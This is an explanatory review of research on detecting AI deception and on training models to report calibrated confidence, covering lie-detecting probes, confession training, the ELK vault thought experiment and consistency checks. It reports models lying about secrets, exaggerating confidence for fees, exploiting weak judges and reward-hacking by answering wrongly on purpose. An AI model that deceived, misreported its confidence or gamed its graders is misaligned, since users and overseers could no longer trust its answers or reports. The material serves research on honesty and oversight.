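A probe can look for dishonesty without relying on what the model reports. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and had it repeat the same statement under both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". They trained a probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the last few words of each statement so that the probe would have to detect the intention to deceive instead of whether the statement was true.

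*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this design reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as detecting concealed insider trading. The original work also claimed to catch at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the original code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73%. The detector is still useful, but if one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 7% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

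The probe also works poorly on many other kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten datasets with a 9-billion-parameter model and got an average AUROC of 0.69. On MASK's questions about known facts it scored 0.37, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best single probe they found averaged 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight gave 0.80, an upper limit for that approach, since an operator wouldn't know in advance what kind of deception to expect. Earlier probes also sometimes flagged fiction and role-play.

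*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in models' activations that encoded deception. This may explain why a probe that learns to detect one kind of lie misses others. The paper's probes exceeded 90% accuracy on reasoning models but did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters.

Cooney and colleagues at AISI ran a harder test on models trained to keep secrets. One model was trained to treat its user as female but keep this secret. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used feminine endings, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

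| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies by trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on pairs of instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the secret. The first probe's drop is also partly due to the threshold. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent.

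*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes more flexible than the usual ones are highly effective in the same setting, so better probes may recover much of the loss. Neither result shows what would happen if training also rewarded the model for fooling the probe. Cooney and colleagues consider testing this an important next step.

### Why a measure of belief comes first

Testing a lie detector requires examples that are definitely lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough of them. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to have hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector that found no lies in these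 models might therefore have been correct.

The problem is clearest when a lie and an honest answer use the same words. One benchmark includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The expression of doubt is itself the lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried to detect such lies by measuring what the model knows:

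1. They had another AI model, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places.
2. They followed every question with the same denial, "I do not know the answer", as if the model had written it.
3. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference, which gave a direction for "knows the answer".
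4. They scored new denials by how far their activations lay in that direction.

With Llama 3.3, they compared 78 lies with 112 identically worded honest denials. The AUROC was 0.79, while 97.5% of randomly chosen directions scored 0.73 or less. The method also worked on a Mistral model (0.84), barely beat chance directions on a Qwen model, and failed on a Gemma model, for which there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials came from different questions, so some of the signal may reflect the questions. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

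Measuring what a model knows is the same kind of task as estimating its confidence. Repeated neutral questions, the model's own estimate of how likely a statement is to be true, and probes for correctness can all help to establish what the model believes. Evaluators can then compare that belief with what the model says. This comparison is the main way uncertainty quantification could help to detect dishonesty, and it requires a measure of belief that the model can't easily manipulate. The problem is harder when people don't know the right answer, and researchers call this case eliciting latent knowledge.

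But not every use requires a reliable measure of belief. A probe for deceptive intent, or a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, can raise an alarm without showing what the model believes about a particular fact. Cooney and colleagues accept that an imperfect detector could be one of several auditing tools, but they think current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as being 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

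### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own misconduct. The model writes its normal answer and then, on request, a separate confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compared this to an "anonymous tip line" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

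On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. As worded, this seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

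In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to grade both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, presumably because admitting the exploit was easier than inventing a convincing cover story. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that it used relatively little computing power and data. The extra reward for confessing might not be enough for a model with a strong reason to avoid detection.

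Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of failure therefore needs confessions, which can expose things a model knows it did wrong, and confidence scores, which are better suited to mistakes it isn't aware of, as long as it has some doubt.

### Misreporting confidence on purpose

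A model could also lie about its confidence. An agent that is paid for each task it takes on, even if it fails, has a reason to exaggerate. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed this in *The Confidence Game* as a game between an agent and a user who decides whether to delegate each task.

Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to the user, doing it herself costs $40 of effort and delegating costs $10. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 70%:

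100 × p − 10 > 100 − 40, so p > 0.7

Half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. With honest reports, she delegates only the easy ones and gains $20 on each, or $1,000 per 100 tasks. If the agent also claims high confidence on 56% of the hard ones, she delegates 28 hard tasks and loses $40 on each, which turns her $1,000 gain into a $120 loss. If she realises the agent is exaggerating, she works out that a task reported with high confidence has only a 68% chance of success, so she does everything herself and gains nothing. Knowing about the exaggeration protects her from the loss, but she still can't tell which tasks are easy.

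Arghal and colleagues proved that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game, so an agent interested only in fees would do better by departing from it. If the user trusts the reports, she attributes a failure to bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail, and the agent's reputation for honesty doesn't suffer. An agent can also have a reason to understate its confidence, because the user sees how well it performs only when she delegates. In their model, an agent has this reason only if the user believes that most agents are dishonest.

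The 56% rate in the example comes from their experiment in which a language model played the agent. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't have been mistaken about its chances, and it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own chance of success, the incentive made its reports less accurate and less informative. They calculate that this kind of reporting removes 68% of what users would gain from delegating, and that even a user who understands how the agent reports can't recover most of this loss.

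This is good evidence that a language model can misreport its confidence when it has a reason to, but the researchers gave it that reason by assigning it the role of an agent that benefits from delegation. The result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots misreport on purpose. Training can also teach a model to misreport without any such role, if misreporting gets a higher reward. And since models often overstate their confidence with no apparent incentive, a gap between internal and stated confidence isn't enough to show intent. A better test would change only the incentive. If the model's stated confidence changed while its internal estimate stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence of strategic misreporting.

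## Training models to state their confidence, and how the rewards are gamed

Developers decide what training rewards, so they decide whether a model gains anything by admitting doubt. At present it mostly doesn't, because the tests companies use to compare models count right answers, and a model that answers "I don't know" gets the same zero as one that makes up a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives a little, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

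Under this kind of marking, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model that has only learned to predict text will get some of them wrong even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline questions about such facts, which is why they say that hallucinations are not inevitable. But if that training rewards only right answers, the model learns to invent a date instead.

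### Marks for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose a different marking scheme. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the examiner. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is 0.2, so the model should answer. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

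Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, for example in older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used 4,326 factual questions to test how the marking scheme affects a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. In the table, the net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, though the questions didn't mention any penalty.

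| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The figures imply that the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%. A company that ranks its models by accuracy would still reject the safeguard, because accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

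Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the safeguard. GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models could adjust their caution to some extent, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. A model that is careful only when told this would still guess in most conversations.

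### Rewarding a stated probability

Developers can also train a model to state a probability with each answer. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the higher-rewarded ones more likely. The Brier score seems a natural reward, since a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

That is true only if the answer is fixed. A model in training chooses its answer as well as its confidence, and this creates a loophole. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and says so. Because a lower Brier score is better, the reward is the score with a minus sign:

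0.7 × −(0.3)² + 0.3 × −(0.7)² = −0.21

If the model instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and receives the highest possible reward, 0, even though its answer is useless.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The honest 70% answer now earns

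0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × −(0.7)² = 0.49

In general, an honest answer earns p², so the model always does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

The loophole returns if developers put too much weight on calibration. If they multiply the Brier penalty by k, an honest answer earns p − k × p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Right answer + Brier | Right answer + 2 × Brier | Right answer + 3 × Brier |
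|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

When the figure is negative, the model gets more reward by being wrong on purpose. If the penalty is given triple weight, this is true of every question the model has less than a two-thirds chance of getting right. A developer who tripled the penalty to get especially good calibration would be training the model to give up on hard questions.

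### Rewards without the loophole

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. It doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone, since training simply reinforces whatever earns more. They set three conditions for a reward that is safe from it:

1. A right answer earns more when the model states higher confidence, and a wrong answer earns less.
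2. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.
3. If the model is honest about its confidence, its expected reward rises with its chance of being right, so it gains by giving its best answer.

Their main theorem turns these into checks on the reward formula. At any confidence c, raising the stated confidence slightly must reduce the reward for a wrong answer by c/(1 − c) times as much as it increases the reward for a right one. At 80% confidence, for example, the loss must be four times the gain. The reward for a right answer must also be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one, even at the lowest confidence the model can state.

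A reward can be gamed if, at 0% confidence, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. The RLCR reward just avoids this, because it gives 1 − 1 = 0 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With double weight on the Brier penalty, a right answer at 0% confidence scores −1 and a wrong one 0, so the model does better by being wrong. Under log loss, another proper scoring rule, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for being right can offset it.

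The ratio c/(1 − c) is also the penalty in Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme. Tan and colleagues prove that the two approaches are essentially equivalent. Stating 70% confidence is like agreeing to take every exam whose confidence threshold is below 70%, and the reward is the sum of the scores. The RLCR reward is one such sum, weighted toward exams with low thresholds.

### When models took the loophole

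Earlier researchers had warned of this problem but had not shown it in models trained for both accuracy and calibration. Tan and colleagues tested it on small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath) and questions about supplied documents (HotpotQA). In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two documents at random, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model, after training with different rewards.

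| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answer + Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answer + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
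| Right answer + log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Training on the Brier score alone greatly reduced accuracy in every case, while the RLCR reward left it almost unchanged. With double weight on the Brier penalty, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions fell by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that gives up on questions it expects to get wrong. By the end of training, a model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

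The theory is less good at predicting where this happens. On DeepMath the double-weight reward eliminated all correct answers, even to easy problems, but on BigMath it did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. One plausible explanation is that a small model learns a single habit for a whole dataset more easily than it learns to sort questions by difficulty, so BigMath's many easy problems would teach it to keep trying. Tan and colleagues leave the question open, so developers can't yet assume that a flawed reward that did little damage on one dataset will be harmless on others.

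A reward with the loophole can also be safe in practice. When Tan and colleagues cut the weight on log loss to about 0.19, the loophole applied only to answers with less than a 1 in 203 chance of being right. Their model was about as accurate as the one rewarded only for right answers, and it rarely abstained.

Closing the loophole doesn't guarantee good results either. One of their exploit-proof rewards cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. That reward doesn't favour giving up, so the drop probably comes from how training searches for a good strategy.

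### Why training can collapse into always abstaining

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c in between for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". This is the abstention reward that Kalai and colleagues describe. It should teach a model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above c, but with standard training methods, models often learned never to attempt an answer.

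The simplest test was a maze with a difficult goal and a safe square that was easy to reach. The agent soon went to the safe square every time if the reward there was 0.3 or more, and stopped using it if the reward was 0.1. It learned a mixture of seeking the goal and using the safe square only when the reward was around 0.2, and its progress soon stalled.

The reason is that an agent learns only from what it tries. Suppose a model starts out solving 5% of problems of a certain kind and earns 0.4 for abstaining. Abstaining is the better choice for now, so training pushes the model towards it, although with practice it might have learned to solve 60% of them. Once it solves only one problem in a thousand because it almost never tries, the method has very little to learn from. In a simplified model with three outcomes, the push towards success is the chance of success times the gap between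 a success and the average reward:

0.001 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.0006

Arora and colleagues replaced the expected reward with a different objective:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the model can't settle on always abstaining. In the same example, the push towards success is about 0.6, a thousand times stronger. In practice, all the right answers in a batch of attempts share a fixed amount of credit, so a single right answer gets as much credit as thirty would together. If no attempt in the batch is right, only the part that discourages errors has any effect.

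They trained one model to work at five levels of caution, each with its own value of c and its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The model also had a higher success rate and a lower error rate than models trained with RLCR that abstained when their confidence fell below a chosen threshold.

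This is a large improvement, but the model was still less cautious than its training reward required. An error rate of 79.1% leaves at most 20.9% right, so the cautious version got at most 17.8% right. At most two-thirds of the answers it gave were therefore correct, although with c set to 0.8 it should have answered only when it was more than 80% sure. Under Kalai and colleagues' marking, where a wrong answer would then lose 4 points, it would score below a model that declined every question. It would score higher than that model only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about twice the reward for a right one.

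Part of the reason may be that the new objective differs slightly from the reward. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right and c is 0.8, the reward is highest when the model always abstains, but the objective is highest when it answers 40% of the time. This is because the objective heavily penalises never succeeding.

Arora and colleagues also tested the method on the game Minesweeper, where a player can stop uncovering squares instead of risking a mine. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% of its games and hit a mine in 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when a gamble was its only chance of a reward. With c at 0.5, the method raised wins to 77.4% and cut mine hits to 6.0%. They suggest that caution kept the model in winnable positions. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks, where deciding what counts as a safe fallback is harder.

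Standard methods don't always collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that moderate rewards for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that standard training worked in the maze when the reward for the safe option was below the agent's current success rate, since larger models usually start with a higher success rate.

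### Vague claims, easy claims and weak judges

Even a reward without the loophole can encourage a model to choose claims that are hard to get wrong. Suppose a user asks for someone's date of birth, and the model is 30% sure it is 30 September and 90% sure it is in the autumn. If the marker accepts any true statement, the expected RLCR reward is 0.09 for the date and 0.81 for the season.

A vague answer is often the honest one. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response that it is confident enough about, which may be the season of an event rather than its exact date. But the reward doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that is 80% sure of the exact date would still earn more by giving the season.

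Longer texts offer more room for this. Suppose a biography contains five claims the model is 60% sure of and five it is 95% sure of. If the reward is the average over claims, the model can raise it from 0.63 to 0.90 by leaving out the five doubtful claims, which may be the ones the reader wanted. If the reward is the total, the model can raise it by adding obvious facts. These are predictions from the incentives. The experiments by Damani, Tan, Arora and their colleagues couldn't have revealed such behaviour, because they used games or questions with short answers.

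Short answers avoid that problem but still need reliable grading. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a program that compares the model's answer with a list of accepted answers may reject a correct one that isn't on the list. Training on such errors teaches the model to be less confident than it should be. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because automatic grading errors could make training unstable.

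When another AI model judges the answers, the stated confidence becomes a forecast of that judge's approval. If the judge approves 66% of a model's answers although only 60% are right, the model gets the highest reward by stating 66% confidence. It can increase its reward further by choosing answers to suit the judge. An invented answer that the judge approves 80% of the time gets an expected reward of 0.64, compared with 0.44 for an honest answer approved 66% of the time. The model would then state 80% confidence in a falsehood, and it would appear perfectly calibrated to anyone who measured it with the same judge. OpenAI's experiment with confessions shows that a model can learn to exploit a weak judge in this way.

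### Whether trained calibration carries over to new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares it with the same model before this training and with a version rewarded only for right answers. For that version, they also measured confidence in two other ways, with a separately trained classifier and from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

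| Model and source of confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right answers only, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
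| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration transferred only in part. The error of 0.21 is about half the model's error before training, but seven times the trained model's error on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues say the remaining error is often high. Discrimination transferred almost completely, although an AUROC of 0.68 is modest. Both alternatives lost much more discrimination.

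An operator with some checked examples of a new task can use them to repair calibration, as Shen did, but not discrimination. For questions that nobody can check, the operator can't repair calibration either.

The results were weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics. The calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, where the AUROC was 0.60. They also tried first training the model on 500 examples of doubts about its own solutions, written by another model. This warm-up reduced the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model had lost some of what it had learned.

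Some evidence suggests that abstention also transfers to other subjects. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, a set of questions, many with no good answer, on subjects such as history and medicine. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should decline and few of the others. The model's score rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590.

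Strong models make too few mistakes for these methods to learn from, a problem Hager and colleagues raise for probes. They point out that leading models' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. If a developer trains a strong model on questions it nearly always gets right, the model can earn almost the full reward by stating 99% confidence every time.

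### Self-knowledge or a manner of speaking

An overconfident model could lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence in every answer, but its confidence would still not indicate which answers are wrong. RLCR also raised the AUROC, so it did more than this.

A model could still raise its AUROC by recognising hard questions without judging its answers. Damani and colleagues' version of HotpotQA makes this easy, because they removed one or both of the essential documents from two-thirds of the training questions, and a model can learn to notice when something is missing. This self-knowledge is useful but limited, because the model can't use it to tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

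One of their experiments suggests that the model can also judge its individual answers. They sampled several answers to each question and took a vote, weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence. This was more accurate than an unweighted vote. If the model judged only the difficulty of the question, it would give every answer to that question the same confidence, and the weights would make no difference.

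Much of this knowledge seems to have been in the model already. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the model rewarded only for right answers was no better than chance, but its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. On that dataset, RLCR seems mainly to have taught the model to report something it could already compute, which still makes it more honest about how sure it is. On new tasks, RLCR's stated confidence was clearly better than the token probabilities, so training may have added some knowledge as well.

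RLCR asks the model to discuss what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this discussion, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for right answers to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. On mathematics problems, the discussions were often generic and not tied to particular steps of the solution, so they would be little help to a reader looking for the mistake.

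## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted where nobody can check the answer

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right. People also want AI for questions whose answers they can't check, such as whether millions of lines of code hide a vulnerability, or whether a drug will cause harm in thirty years. Anyone who relies on a model's confidence there has to infer that it is accurate:

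1. On questions with known answers, the model was right about 90% of the time when it stated 90%.
2. It arrives at its confidence in the same way on questions that nobody can check.
3. Its 90% answers to those questions are therefore right about 90% of the time.

The second step can fail because clues that indicate right answers on easy questions may not indicate them on hard ones. Suppose a model's confidence depends mostly on how familiar a question looks. The model gets familiar questions right in school science, but a familiar research question may be one that many people have written about without settling it.

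A model's confidence can also be unreliable when people's verdicts serve as the answer key, because the model may learn to predict what people would accept instead of what is true. Suppose model A estimates whether a claim is true and model B estimates whether people would accept it. On easy claims, people accept exactly the true ones. They accept 95% of hard claims, though only 60% of hard claims are true.

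| | Easy claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Actually true | 80% | 60% |
| Accepted by people | 80% | 95% |
| Model A's confidence | 80% | 60% |
| Model B's confidence | 80% | 95% |
| Calibration error against the truth, A / B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.35 |
| Calibration error against people's verdicts, A / B | 0 / 0 | 0.35 / 0 |

No test on the easy claims can distinguish the two models. On the hard claims, an evaluator who trusted people's verdicts would conclude that B is perfectly calibrated and A is badly underconfident. This is an extreme case of Chen and colleagues' "judge problem."

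### The diamond in the vault

The best-known analysis of this failure is by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. They imagine an AI that runs a high-security vault and protects a diamond from thieves. It has three parts:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next.
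2. A search tries many plans and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.
3. A reporter, attached to the predictor's internal computation, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

In one thought experiment, a model called the predictor predicts what a security camera will show if a plan to protect a diamond is carried out. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and their footage would look perfect. The predictor must represent the tampering internally, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge means training another model, the reporter, to report such facts.

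Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand, and at least two very different reporters would answer those cases perfectly. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
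|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief fakes the footage, then takes the diamond | diamond | no | yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters earn the same reward. If people mislabel a few of those cases, the human simulator earns more, because it copies their mistakes.

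Asking the reporter for a probability doesn't help. A reporter that simulates a human would give the probability that a careful viewer would give, perhaps 99%, and its probabilities could be perfectly calibrated in training. In use, the search selects plans that produce good footage, and a plan that fools the camera looks as good as one that protects the diamond. If 30% of the chosen plans fooled the camera, the reporter would still give 99% but be right only 70% of the time.

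Christiano and colleagues proposed fixes to the training and looked for a way each could fail. In one proposal, a person runs the vault, tampers with it in ways that fool other viewers, and then labels what really happened. These labels would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But the reporter could instead simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a human could invent, and it would still miss tricks that no human understands.

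Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator always answers "yes" when the footage looks fine. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation the viewer would consider possible. It might then answer "no" 1% of the time, but those answers would be unrelated to whether anyone had tampered with the camera.

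### Whether the probabilities obey logic

People can catch some wrong probabilities without knowing the answer. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. If the model bets at those odds, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, making $0.20 whether or not the bill passes.

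The contradiction also reveals miscalibration before any vote takes place. If the model gives 60% to both "the bill will pass" and "the bill will not pass" for each of 100 bills, exactly 100 of the 200 statements will turn out true. Its 60% forecasts will therefore be right 50% of the time, a calibration error of 0.10, though nobody can yet say which ones are wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes tests of this kind for systems that outperform people. It applies them to Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human, so no human can mark its evaluation of a difficult position. But if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's rating should stay the same. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000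 such positions, its rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 (0.09%). A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A system with an excellent overall record can therefore still make plain errors in particular judgements.

Language models did much worse. In 10.9% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Telling the model to consider both versions of the question cut this to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

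These models are now old, but the tests have improved. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts against ten logical rules and measures each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. The formula penalises contradictions more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite score 0.010, the limit for a pass, while 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The bill example scores 0.041. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the test of opposites on more than half of the questions.

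Paleka and colleagues then checked whether less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores once the answers were known. A correlation of 1 would mean that the less consistent of any two forecasters always had the worse score.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
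| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on university-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than exam results did, so part of the correlation reflects general ability, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy much better, although they tested few forecasters.

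A model can pass many of these tests without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, though it fails the one about conditional probabilities because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the rules they targeted, but didn't reliably make it more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Training a model to pass these tests could therefore make the results useless as evidence that its confidence can be trusted.

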